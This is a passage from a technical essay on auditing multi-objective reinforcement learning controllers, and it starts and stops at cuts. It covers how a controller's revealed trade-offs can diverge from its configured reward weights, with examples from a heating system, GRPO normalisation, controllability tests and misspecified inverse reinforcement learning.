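| Policy | Total regret at 0.75 | From inefficiency | From misplacement |
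|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| P | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D, deterministic policies only | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| D, randomising allowed | 3.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

For P, moving first to B recovers 1 point at any weight, and then moving from B to A recovers the other 0.75. More training might correct the first part. For the second, the auditor should check the weights and scaling constants. For D, the auditor should first ask whether the operators wanted a minimum level of comfort, because if they did, regret under linear weights is the wrong measure.

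The position of an inefficient policy depends on how the auditor moves it to the front. Suppose randomising is allowed. Holding P's comfort fixed and improving its saving leads to a point between B and C, where the exchange rate is 0.57. Holding its saving fixed and improving its comfort leads to a point between A and B, where the rate is 2. The more inefficient a policy is, the less precisely the auditor can determine its position.

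### Errors in the reference front

Since the auditor also has to learn the reference front, an apparent fault in the controller may be an error in the reference. If the auditor trains five policies for each weight and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is partly due to luck, and a sound controller will look inefficient by comparison. To avoid this, Liebeskind and colleagues chose their settings on five two-week periods and reported results on other periods. A reference policy may also exploit a flaw in the simulator that would bring no benefit in the real building.

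The opposite error is to use a reference that is too weak. *ThermoLLM* (2026) compares five heating and cooling controllers in six combinations of climate and season, and counts a controller as on the front if none of the other four dominates it. Its own controller is on the front by this test in all six. This is a fair way to compare the five, but a sixth controller might dominate them all. Even in Röpke and colleagues' experiments, the "true" front is the union of the fronts found by all methods in all runs, so if every method missed a policy, the omission would not count as an error.

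Training with different algorithms helps to detect weak references. In the Brussels house, the two learning algorithms and the model predictive controller produced fronts that were close together, and at the largest weight their energy use differed by at most 2 per cent. A controller that used 10 per cent more energy there for the same comfort would very probably be inefficient, but a gap of 1 or 2 per cent would be only weak evidence of inefficiency.

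The auditor also cannot safely reuse one building's reference policies in another. *BEAVER* (Liu, Umenberger and Chen, 2025) tested multi-objective methods on buildings with different climates and thermal properties, and found that performance deteriorated under some of these changes. If the reference policies come from another building, a controller tuned to its own building could outperform all of them and still be wasteful.

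Mapping the front takes much more computation when there are more objectives. If the tolerance is a tenth of each objective's range, IPRO needs at most 19 searches for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. At 1.2 million steps per search, as in the Brussels house, three objectives could take 325 million steps, not counting any search for good settings.

In *C-MORL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) aim to cover the whole front more efficiently. They train a few policies at fixed weights, pick those in the emptiest parts of the front, and improve one objective at a time while keeping the others above a minimum. They report up to 35 per cent more hypervolume than earlier methods on tasks with up to nine objectives, including energy management in buildings. Hypervolume measures the front as a whole, so a high value doesn't establish that the front is accurate near the audited controller.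 For an audit with many objectives, it may be better to run constrained searches around that controller alone.

Finally, the audited policy may belong to a different class from the reference policies. In an example from Röpke, an agent earns 3 on one objective each time it collects a package and 3 on the other each time it delivers one, and both actions return it to the same state. A deterministic policy without memory must always collect or always deliver, so with a discount factor of 0.98 its only possible returns are (150, 0) and (0, 150). A policy that remembers its last action can alternate and earn about (76, 74). If the reference policies were all deterministic and without memory, an auditor would find no point near this policy on their front.

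Differences in information have a similar effect. Liebeskind and colleagues' model predictive controller receives exact weather forecasts, so a controller without forecasts would fall short of that reference even if it made the best possible use of its sensors. The auditor should give the reference policies the same inputs, memory and permitted actions as the audited one, and state these conditions with the result. A second reference with better inputs can then show how much of the remaining shortfall more information would remove.

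## How far the revealed trade-off can diverge from the configured weights

After estimating a policy's trade-off, an auditor can compare it with the weights the operators configured. The auditor can express the gap in weights, in exchange rates or in lost return, and the same controller can look better or worse depending on the measure.

### Three measures on one case

Suppose the operators of the invented heating system configure a comfort weight of 0.8, and the auditor finds the system running policy B, which scores 7 on comfort and 6 on saving. At 0.8 the best policy is A, which scores 10 on comfort and 0 on saving. B is optimal only for comfort weights from 0.36 to 0.67.

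| Measure | Configured | Policy B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on comfort | 0.8 | at most 0.67 | at least 0.13 |
| Units of saving per unit of comfort | 4 | at most 2 | at least a factor of 2 |
| Weighted return at 0.8 | 8 (policy A) | 6.8 | regret of 1.2 |

The gap in weights is the least useful of these because, like the weights, it depends on the units. If saving were measured in units a tenth of the size, the gap would shrink from 0.13 to 0.02, but the exchange rates would still differ by a factor of 2.

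The exchange rate shows that the system undervalues comfort, but not whether this matters much. The regret measures how much it matters by the operators' own standard. Dividing the regret by a weight converts it to physical units, so a regret of 1.2 is equivalent to losing 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 units of comfort or 1.2 / 0.2 = 6 units of saving. Running B instead of A is as bad as running A and losing 1.5 units of comfort with no extra saving. The operators will also want to see the actual difference in results, which is 3 units less comfort and 6 units more saving under B.

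### How the front's shape affects the divergence

A small regret doesn't guarantee that the trade-off is close to the configured one. As an illustration, take a front that is a quarter circle of radius R around the origin, and scale the weights to have a length of one instead of a sum of one. The best policy for a given weight direction is then the point on the circle in that direction, where the weighted return is R. A policy δ radians further round the circle scores R cos δ, so its regret is

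ε = R(1 − cos δ) ≈ Rδ²/2

Solving for δ gives an error in the weight direction of about √(2ε/R) radians. The distance along the front is Rδ, or about √(2εR).

With R = 100 and ε = 0.5, the policy loses 0.5 per cent of the best possible return but can still be 0.1 radians, or 10 units, from the optimum. If the operators configured an exchange rate of 1, the policy's rate could be 1.22. Regret grows with the square of the distance from the optimum, so a loss of 2 per cent allows a distance of 20 units and a rate of 1.51.

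A more sharply curved front has a smaller R. The same regret of 0.5 then allows a larger error in the weights but a smaller one in the results:

| Radius | Error in weight direction | Shift along the front | Exchange rate instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 radians | 5 units | 1.51 |
| 100 | 0.1 radians | 10 units | 1.22 |
| 400 | 0.05 radians | 20 units | 1.11 |

The revealed trade-off can diverge most from the configured weights at corners and along straight stretches of the front. B is at a corner of the heating front, so comfort weights of 0.38 and 0.65 both make B optimal, although their exchange rates differ by a factor of three. If the system may randomise, the front is straight between B and C, and at a comfort weight of 4/11 every point on that stretch is optimal, with comfort anywhere from 0 to 7.

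Real fronts are less regular than a circle, but the same reasoning applies locally. In Liebeskind and colleagues' Brussels house, a large divergence between two high discomfort weights would be almost harmless, because energy use hardly changes in that range. But on a nearly straight part of a front, training could get within half a per cent of the best return, which most engineers would call a success, and still leave the building noticeably colder than the operators intended.

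### Reward scales and normalisation

The simplest cause of divergence is that the rewards are on different scales. In the version of the game Snake used by de las Heras Molins and colleagues, eating food gives a reward of 0.1, eating another snake's remains gives 0.01 and a collision gives -1. With equal weights, one collision cancels the reward from ten pieces of food or a hundred pieces of remains. A policy that puts avoiding collisions ahead of almost everything else is then following its weights correctly, even if the person who set them expected equal weights to mean something else. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, warns that a reward with high variance can dominate the sum even when the other rewards have considerable weight.

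Engineers often correct for scale by normalising, but the order of the steps matters. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, samples several answers to each prompt. It then makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With several rewards r_k and weights w_k, there are two ways to compute this:

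sum first: (w·r − average of w·r) / (standard deviation of w·r)

normalise first: Σ_k w_k · (r_k − average of r_k) / σ_k

where σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k. *MO-GRPO* (2025) finds that ordinary GRPO can optimise one objective at the expense of the others, and rescales the rewards by their variances to prevent this. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward first, because summing first discards information. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards with equal weights and the algorithm samples two answers. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both.

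But normalising the rewards before summing them changes their weights. The second formula multiplies r_k by w_k/σ_k, and subtracting the average doesn't affect which policies training favours. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the normalisation statistics stay fixed, training follows Σ_k (w_k/σ_k) J_k, where J_k is the expected reward on objective k. Summing first keeps the original weights. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that dividing the summed reward by its spread changes the size of the update but not the relative weights.

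This could explain the heating system's behaviour. Suppose the comfort reward has a standard deviation of 2 and the saving reward has one of 0.5. The effective weights are then 0.8/2 = 0.4 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The exchange rate falls from 4 to 1, and B becomes the best policy. Training would have worked correctly, but with these effective weights instead of the ones in the settings file.

Whether this is an error depends on what the operators meant by the weights. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, shows that when each reward is normalised first, two outputs with the same weighted reward no longer receive the same advantage. The paper regards this as an improvement because it retains more detail about each reward. That is reasonable if a weight is meant to set how much an objective influences training. But if it is meant to set the value of each degree-hour or kilowatt-hour,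 normalising first changes that value.

A reward's effective weight may also change during training. If a policy earns a yes-or-no reward half of the time, the standard deviation is 0.5. Once it earns the reward 98 per cent of the time, the standard deviation is 0.14, so normalising over a whole batch of answers makes the effective weight 3.6 times as large. GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalises separately for each prompt. Olaleye and colleagues point out that yes-or-no rewards in groups of four have a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it isn't zero, so with per-prompt normalisation the problem mainly affects graded rewards.

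Summing the rewards first keeps their relative weights within each prompt, but GRPO still gives more weight to prompts on which the total reward varies little. This can shift the overall balance between accuracy and length if accuracy varies mostly on some prompts and length on others.

An attempt to correct for correlated rewards can even reverse a weight. Olaleye and colleagues argue that when two rewards rise and fall together, a weighted sum counts their shared variation twice. They remove the correlation before adding the rewards, so that the weights apply to uncorrelated components. For two rewards with weights a > b > 0, the lighter one then gets a negative effective weight whenever the correlation exceeds

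2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics task with those weights on accuracy and format, the correlation reached about 0.98, and the effective weights on the normalised rewards were 2.94 and −2.01. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. An auditor who considered only non-negative weights might find none that explain the resulting model and conclude that it was badly trained.

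To check for all these effects, the auditor needs the training code and the standard deviations recorded during training. The auditor should compare the revealed weights with both w and w/σ. If they match w/σ, the operators can correct the problem by changing the weights or the normalisation, but more training with the same settings won't help.

### Training that stops short of the best policy

Even when the weights reach the algorithm unchanged, training may not find the best policy for those weights. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. The table gives averages over five runs.

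| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The first two methods add the same two rewards with the same weights. The second never learned the format, and its accuracy was slightly lower than the first's, so no positive weights could explain its results as a deliberate trade-off. GDPO did better than both on both objectives. Different effective weights alone can't explain this gain, because if GRPO had already reached the Pareto front, changing them would have improved one objective only by worsening the other.

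The apparent trade-off can also depend on when training stops. In a mathematics task, Liu and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1-1.5B for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. An auditor who tested the model at step 100 would have inferred a far greater weight on length than one who tested it at step 400, although the reward weights were the same throughout.

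Liu and colleagues also report that changing the weights had little effect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and the length weight set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. On AIME, a set of competition problems, reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to models mainly optimizing the easier reward, whatever its weight.

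There is another possible explanation, which their own results allow us to check. They also trained models with a length reward that the model earned only if the answer was correct. With GDPO and equal weights, the two kinds of length reward gave these results on AIME:

| Length reward | Correct | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| For every short answer | 53.1% | 99.8% |
| Only for short answers that are also correct | 57.7% | 87.7% |

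Score both models on the original objectives, with a weight of 1 on correctness and w on length. The first has the higher total when

53.1 + 99.8w > 57.7 + 87.7w

or w > 0.38. Of these two models, the first is therefore better at length weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the second only at 0.25. This is just where the behaviour changed in the experiment. The model may have been at a corner of the front, where the same policy is best for a wide range of weights.

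The calculation is rough, because these are test results and GDPO rescales the rewards during training. For GRPO it puts the switch at 0.11, but overlong answers on AIME had already increased at 0.25 in the experiment. Still, if a policy doesn't respond to the weights, an auditor should consider other explanations before concluding that it was poorly trained.

Lowering the weight on the conditional length reward steadily increased the share of overlong answers. Operators who want to prioritize correctness may therefore do better to change the reward than to keep adjusting its weight. The auditor then has to use the new reward in the comparison too.

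### Weights that change after training

A fixed policy keeps its old trade-off when operators change their priorities. Suppose the heating system was trained with a comfort weight of 0.5, for which B is the best policy, and the operators later write 0.8 in the settings file without retraining it. For comfort weights w above 2/3, the regret of keeping B is

10w − (7w + 6(1 − w)) = 9w − 6

The operators' regret is zero up to a weight of 0.67, then rises to 0.3 at 0.7, 1.2 at 0.8 and 2.1 at 0.9. The auditor can recognise this case by comparing the date of the last training run with that of the last settings change, and by checking whether the revealed set contains the old weight.

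A controller that takes the weights as an input doesn't need retraining when the weights change, but it may not respond to them properly. De las Heras Molins and colleagues define *controllability* as the degree to which changing the weights changes behaviour as intended. They show why two standard measures can fail to detect a lack of controllability.

Hypervolume doesn't take into account which weights produced which policy. *Expected utility* does use the weights:

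expected utility = average over w of the largest w·v in the agent's set of return vectors

Taking the largest value in the formula means assuming that, for each w, the agent runs the best policy it has, which may not be true.

Suppose a heating controller has its weight input reversed, so that for a comfort weight of w it runs the policy that is best for 1 − w. It can still run A, B and C, so it gets the maximum hypervolume. With all weights equally likely, its expected utility is 7.73, the same as a controller that works perfectly. But the average weighted return it delivers is only 3.18, less than the 6.5 delivered by a controller that always ran B, whatever the weight.

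### A direct test of controllability

For each objective, de las Heras Molins and colleagues instead compute Spearman's rank correlation between its weight and the agent's return on it. They rank the tested weights and the returns from lowest to highest, then correlate the two sets of ranks. A result of 1 means the return always rises with the weight, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the return always falls as the weight rises.

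The experiments used three games. In Tetris, the objectives are dropping pieces quickly, clearing several lines at once and rotating pieces. In Snake, many snakes compete on one grid, with the three objectives described above. The third is a simplified battle arena game in which two teams of five try to avoid dying, gain experience and destroy enemy towers.

In each game they compared three agents. The first was trained by PPO on the plain sum of the rewards. The second was trained with randomly drawn weights that its network didn't receive as input, so it had to learn one policy for all of them. The third, a multi-objective version of PPO, received the weights as an input. They trained 30 copies of each agent, kept the best copy, and ran it for 30 batches of games, giving the third agent different weights in each batch.

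| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Rank correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle arena | Plain sum | 1.33 | 2.31 | none |
| | Hidden weights | 0.34 | 1.65 | none |
| | Weights as input | 0.37 | 1.69 | dying 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | Plain sum | 1.17 | 1.99 | none |
| | Hidden weights | 0.31 | 1.76 | none |
| | Weights as input | 1.02 | 1.97 | food −0.16, remains −0.66, collisions 0.96 |
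| Tetris | Plain sum | 0.13 | 5.68 | none |
| | Hidden weights | 0.12 | 5.71 | none |
| | Weights as input | 0.43 | 5.82 | lines 0.87, dropping 0.73, rotating 0.70 |

In the battle arena and Snake, the agent trained on the plain sum scores best on both standard measures, even though changing the weights has no effect on it. Its high scores in the battle arena have some basis, because it played so much better that operators might prefer it for most weights. Some of its score may be luck, since its 30 batches are repeated runs of one policy and the formula uses the best batch for each w. But neither measure shows whether an operator could change the agent's priorities.

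Two other measures are little better. *Sparsity*, the average distance between neighbouring solutions, distinguishes the controllable agent in all three games because its results are more spread out, but it doesn't show whether those results match the weights. In Snake, the average cosine similarity between weights and returns was 0.783 for both the fixed agent and the controllable one.

The separate correlations show which weights have their intended effect. All three do in Tetris, but in Snake, raising the weight on remains made the agent eat less of them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect the design of the reward is the cause. The reward scales may contribute, because the weights are evenly spaced while the collision reward is a hundred times as large, so the weight on collisions probably determines most of the behaviour.

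But a negative correlation doesn't prove that an agent is malfunctioning. With three objectives, even an optimal agent's return on one of them can fall as its weight rises, because the other two weights are changing as well. Suppose the only policies are X, with returns of (5, 10, 0), and Y, with returns of (4, 0, 10). X is best for weights of (0.3, 0.7, 0) and Y is best for (0.4, 0, 0.6), so the return on the first objective falls from 5 to 4 as its weight rises from 0.3 to 0.4. An auditor can avoid this by raising one weight at a time and keeping the others in the same proportion. The others then act as a single objective, so an optimal agent's return on the first can't fall.

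Rank correlation also ignores the size of the response. If a controller's comfort score rises steadily from 7.0 to 7.1 as the comfort weight increases from 0 to 1, the correlation is perfect but the setting is almost useless. Auditors can use rank correlation as a good first test of the weight input, then measure exchange rates or regret at several settings.

A controllable agent may also take time to respond to new weights. In one game of Tetris, the researchers moved all the weight to rotating pieces halfway through. After a short delay, which they attribute to the network's memory, the agent rotated pieces much more often. An auditor who changes the configured weights should therefore let the agent run for a while before recording its choices.

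### Goals that separate under new conditions

A policy may also make the intended trade-off during training and a different one later. Suppose an office is always occupied from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. during training, and comfort counts only when people are present. A controller that heats by the clock then earns the same reward as one that responds to the occupancy sensor. If the company later moves work to an evening shift, the first controller heats the empty building in the morning and lets it cool in the evening while people are there. Someone who inferred its weights from the evening logs would conclude that it undervalues comfort, but raising the comfort weight might only make it heat more in the morning.

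Language models provide related evidence, because some qualities of text usually occur together. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues tested how models handle requests that separate them. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts with specified changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Simple formulas score each quality from 0 to 1, so both the request and the result are points in a four-dimensional space. The distance between them is the *steering error*, which has two components:

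- *miscalibration*, too much or too little change in the requested direction, as a fraction of the requested change
- *orthogonality*, the unrequested change, as a fraction of all the change that occurred

Difficult texts are often formal, although the formulas for difficulty and formality don't require this. Llama-3.3-70B made texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read. Its median steering error was 0.404 for requests that moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 for requests that moved them in opposite directions. An auditor who tested only the usual combinations would have overestimated how well the model can separate the two.

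### Requested and achieved trade-offs in language models

On the full test of 2,048 requests, Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, which corresponds to a change about 46 degrees off the requested direction. Chang and colleagues found that larger Llama models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but hardly better at avoiding side effects.

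The models could produce better answers than they usually did. When the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B wrote four versions and the researchers kept the one closest to the request, its median steering error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one version. The researchers therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning in a simpler test, with only difficulty and formality and one requested change at a time. The table gives averages for three choices of reward.

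| Error that training penalised | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Penalising only one kind of error made the other worse. Penalising the full steering error brought the model's outputs much closer to the requests, but side effects stayed at about their original level. The original model's low orthogonality is partly misleading because it had copied 13 per cent of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

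Training also appeared to separate difficulty from formality. Before training, average orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.216 for requests that moved the two together and 0.330 for requests that moved them apart. After training, the values were 0.322 and 0.317. Chang and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as better independent control, but it shrank mostly because scores worsened on requests that moved the two together. Scores on the harder requests, which moved them apart, improved by only 0.013.

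These requests specify a target, not how much of one objective to give up for another, so the errors can't be converted into exchange rates. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to configured weights. It trains Llama models to balance humour with helpfulness, and harmlessness with helpfulness, for different numerical preferences. *Kendall's tau*, another rank correlation, measures how closely the order of the rewards matches the order of the preferences.

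| Method | Tau, humour and helpfulness | Tau, harmlessness and helpfulness | Average distance between results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with preferences in the prompt (their method) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| A separate model for each set of weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Mixing the parameters of two trained models | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| Desired rewards in the prompt, without reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.31 |

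The paper claims that its method is more controllable than all the others, but on tau, the rank correlation, it only ties with training a separate model for each set of weights. Both methods put the results in the right order, but the results of the paper's method are about 40 per cent further apart. Two methods can therefore have a perfect rank correlation and still respond quite differently to the same change in preferences.

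He et al. also give an example in which linear weights appear to fail. An agent divides its time between fishing and gathering wood. When they trained PPO with nine weightings of the two rewards, one objective often dominated, so the results did not follow the requested preferences. Their own method produced results close to the requested proportions.

The difference may come from what the numbers mean. Their method treats a preference as a target for the rewards themselves and penalises the distance between the two. Linear weights instead set how much of one reward makes up for losing some of another. If an hour of fishing always means giving up the same amount of wood, the Pareto front is straight, and the best policy for nearly any weights is to spend all the time on one activity. An agent that only fishes could then be following its linear weights correctly, even though the operators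 wanted some of each. Before reporting a divergence, the auditor should ask whether the operators meant their numbers as targets or as linear weights.

### Rewards that never expressed the intended trade-off

The configured weights, which served as the standard in all the cases so far, may themselves be wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars without running the trained policies. They considered three journeys: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

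Most people would rather leave a car parked than have it make a drive that is certain to end in a crash. Knox and colleagues could compute the total reward for both outcomes under nine reward functions, and seven of these gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. A policy that maximised one of those seven could match its configured weights exactly and still be unacceptable.

For a finer comparison, they computed *indifference points*. Let G be the total reward of a journey, and let p be the probability that a car which sets out arrives safely. The reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

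G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crashes)

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 100 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre journey, arriving earns 10, crashing halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked earn the same on average when there are 9.5 successful journeys for each crash, which is one crash per 100 kilometres (95 on successful journeys plus 5 before the crash). Driving therefore earns more than staying parked even for a car that crashes every 101 kilometres. With a penalty of only 4, even crashing halfway would earn 1 point and beat staying parked.

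Distance driven per collision is an exchange rate that anyone can judge. Knox and colleagues compared the nine published reward functions with estimates of how far people in the United States drive per collision reported to the police. None required driving more safely than a drunk 16- to 17-year-old. Even under the most cautious, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such drivers would count as acceptable. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

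A large collision penalty can teach an inexperienced agent never to drive at all, which is one argument for a small penalty. This might justify a low weight early in training, but it is not a reason to keep the weight low. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

How engineers choose the weights also affects what a divergence means. Knox and colleagues obtained first-hand accounts of the design process for eight of the publications, and in all eight cases the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy was satisfactory. Such weights may compensate for faults in the training. Suppose the heating engineers want a comfort weight of 0.5, but their training method underweights comfort, so they raise the configured weight to 0.8 until the system runs B. The auditor would find a regret of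 1.2 against the configured weight, even though B is what the engineers wanted. If they then improved the training method and left the weight at 0.8, the system would move to A. The divergence from the configured weight would disappear, but the building would be more expensive to heat than anyone intended.

The auditor should therefore also ask the operators what trade-off they would accept, in physical units, and compare the revealed exchange rate with their answer. For the heating system, the auditor could ask how many kilowatt-hours they would use to avoid one degree-hour of discomfort.

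## Errors from wrong assumptions and from behaviour the audit never sees

When a revealed exchange rate differs from the one the operators wanted, the error may be in the audit rather than the controller. The auditor may have assumed the wrong link between reward and choice, or left out an objective. The controller may also behave differently in situations that neither the logs nor the probes cover.

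### When the behavioural model is wrong

Every method described so far needs a behavioural model, usually one in which the policy is optimal or noisily optimal. If the policy chooses in some other way, the model is *misspecified*.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of an agent on a grid with one reward near the bottom and another near the top. The agent plans at most four steps ahead, so it goes to the bottom reward without ever considering the top one. An observer who assumes noisily optimal choice concludes that the top reward can't be much larger. In random decision problems and a driving simulation, inference was far worse when the observer wrongly assumed noisily optimal choice than when the observer knew how the agent was irrational. A heating controller that plans only an hour ahead would cause the same mistake. It wouldn't preheat for the morning, and an auditor who assumed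 a longer horizon would infer that it gives little weight to comfort.

The auditor may also be wrong about which actions were available. If a lockout stops the boiler from starting before 5 a.m., the auditor can learn nothing about the weights from the lack of earlier preheating. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic.

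Inferring the behavioural model from the same logs doesn't solve the problem. A policy that maximises a reward also minimises its negative, so the same behaviour fits opposite goals depending on whether the model assumes maximising or minimising. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out such degenerate answers. An auditor can get around this for a controller, because the controllers they train for known weights to calibrate the regret also show how the vendor's policies depart from optimal choice.

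### Which departures are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly which departures from each common model still allow the inference to succeed. The auditor observes a policy and finds a reward function that would produce it under the assumed model. The inference succeeds if this reward function gives the same optimal policies as the true one or, under a stricter criterion, the same ranking of all policies. The table gives their results for unlimited data and a completely unknown reward function.

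| Assumed model | Departures that still reveal the optimal policies | Departures that still reveal the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't guarantee the ranking |
| Noisy choice | Any, if the policy takes every action sometimes and gives its highest probability to exactly the optimal ones | A wrong β only |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | A wrong size of bonus only |

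If the discount factor or the model of the building's response is wrong, neither guarantee holds for any of the three behaviour models. The results favour the noisy-choice model over the optimality model, but its tolerance in the middle column concerns only which policies are best, which is not enough for an auditor who wants an exchange rate.

A wrong β is harmless here because the theorem doesn't fix the scale of the reward, so different weights can compensate for the error. In the earlier example, choosing β also determined the weight on comfort because the weights had to add up to one.

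### Why small errors can have large effects

Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, although in 2023 they had expected that it would give one. To measure the distance between two reward functions, they first remove everything that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential-based shaping, and then scale both to the same length. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards. By their formula, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, but 0.5 is a large error on either reading.

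They prove that, however small the error in the discount factor, no distance below 0.5 is guaranteed. The proof uses shaping. Take a reward function and add 0.98x to the reward for some step, then subtract x from the reward for the step after it. With a discount factor of 0.98, the changes cancel for any x, so behaviour can't determine x. If the controller really uses 0.99, they leave

0.98x − 0.99x = −0.01x

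With x = 1,000, this is −10, which could outweigh both comfort and energy. An auditor who assumes 0.98 therefore can't rule out reward functions that would lead to different behaviour at 0.99.

Errors in the simulator have the same effect. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes, and the auditor's simulator makes them equally likely, but in the building the first occurs 60 per cent of the time. A reward of x for the first outcome and −x for the second then averages zero in the simulator but 0.2x in the building.

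A third result is that a small error in the observed probabilities can reverse the conclusion. Skalse and Abate show that for any continuous behavioural model, including the noisy-choice model, two almost identical policies can come from opposite rewards. For example, if a policy preheats 51 per cent of the time, its reward slightly favours preheating, but at 49 per cent its reward slightly favours waiting. Requiring rewards to have a fixed size doesn't prevent this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping.

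All three results are about the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions that the auditor can't tell apart is enough to break the guarantee, even if the pair is implausible.

### Inferring a few weights instead

The worst cases depend on being able to add almost anything to the reward. If the auditor knows the objectives, the reward has to be a weighted sum of them, so 1,000 can't simply be added at one step and subtracted at the next. Skalse and Abate note in 2023 that restricting the reward in a way like this may remove the counterexamples.

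The effect of a wrong discount factor is then easy to calculate. Suppose a controller trained with γ = 0.98 per five-minute step values a degree-hour at 2 kWh. It can spend 3 kWh now to avoid some discomfort three hours, or 36 steps, later. That comfort counts for 0.98³⁶ = 0.48 of its full value, so the controller starts preheating at 3.1 degree-hours. An auditor who assumes γ = 0.99 uses a factor of 0.70 and infers a rate of 1.39 kWh. In general, the estimate is wrong by a factor of

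(true γ / assumed γ)^k

for comfort that arrives k steps after the energy use. With an assumed value of 0.981, the inferred rate would be 1.93. Small errors in γ now have small effects. Operators also normally know the discount factor used in training, which nobody knows for a person.

The protection fails if the list contains a shaping term, such as the "responsiveness" objective discussed earlier, or objectives that together approximate one. Changing the weight on that term or combination hardly affects the predicted behaviour, so the fit may give it a very large weight to explain a very small discrepancy.

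In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) analyse rewards with a limited number of parameters. Their negative result applies to continuous actions, such as temperature settings. For any log, they construct a policy that is extremely close to the assumed model in every state and makes the logged actions the most likely ones, but whose true parameters are far from the estimate. They do this by altering the probabilities of exactly the logged actions. For example, a controller might make 20.37 °C especially likely but not 20.36 °C. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

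Their positive result is a bound on the average squared error in the parameters:

average squared error ≤ (2/κ) · (average divergence between the true policy and the model)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The bound requires the log-probability of each action, as a function of the parameters, to have curvature of at least κ everywhere. Hong and colleagues report that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward when they tested grid problems and a moon-landing game with both simulated and human data. They also give a simple navigation problem that violates the curvature condition, and Skalse and Abate object that nobody has established when the condition holds.

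For two objectives and a known β, the noisy-choice model meets the condition if every choice involves a trade-off and neither action is nearly certain. For an almost deterministic controller, κ is close to zero and the bound is useless. If β is also unknown, a single choice between two actions can't meet the condition, because it can't determine both the trade-off and β.

The choice of situations therefore matters a great deal. The earlier heating system preheated on 60 per cent of mild mornings and 77 per cent of cold ones, which gave a rate of 3 kWh per degree-hour. Suppose some habit outside the model raises the first figure to 62 per cent. The equations become

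c − 2e = 0.5 and 2c − 3e = 1.2

and the rate jumps to 4.5. If the auditor had instead combined the mild mornings with mornings on which avoiding a degree-hour takes 4 kWh, the same habit would have changed the rate only from 3 to 3.1. Mild and cold mornings offer degree-hours at 2 and 1.5 kWh, both below the true rate, so the estimate is an extrapolation. Prices of 2 and 4 kWh lie on either side of it.

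### An objective missing from the list

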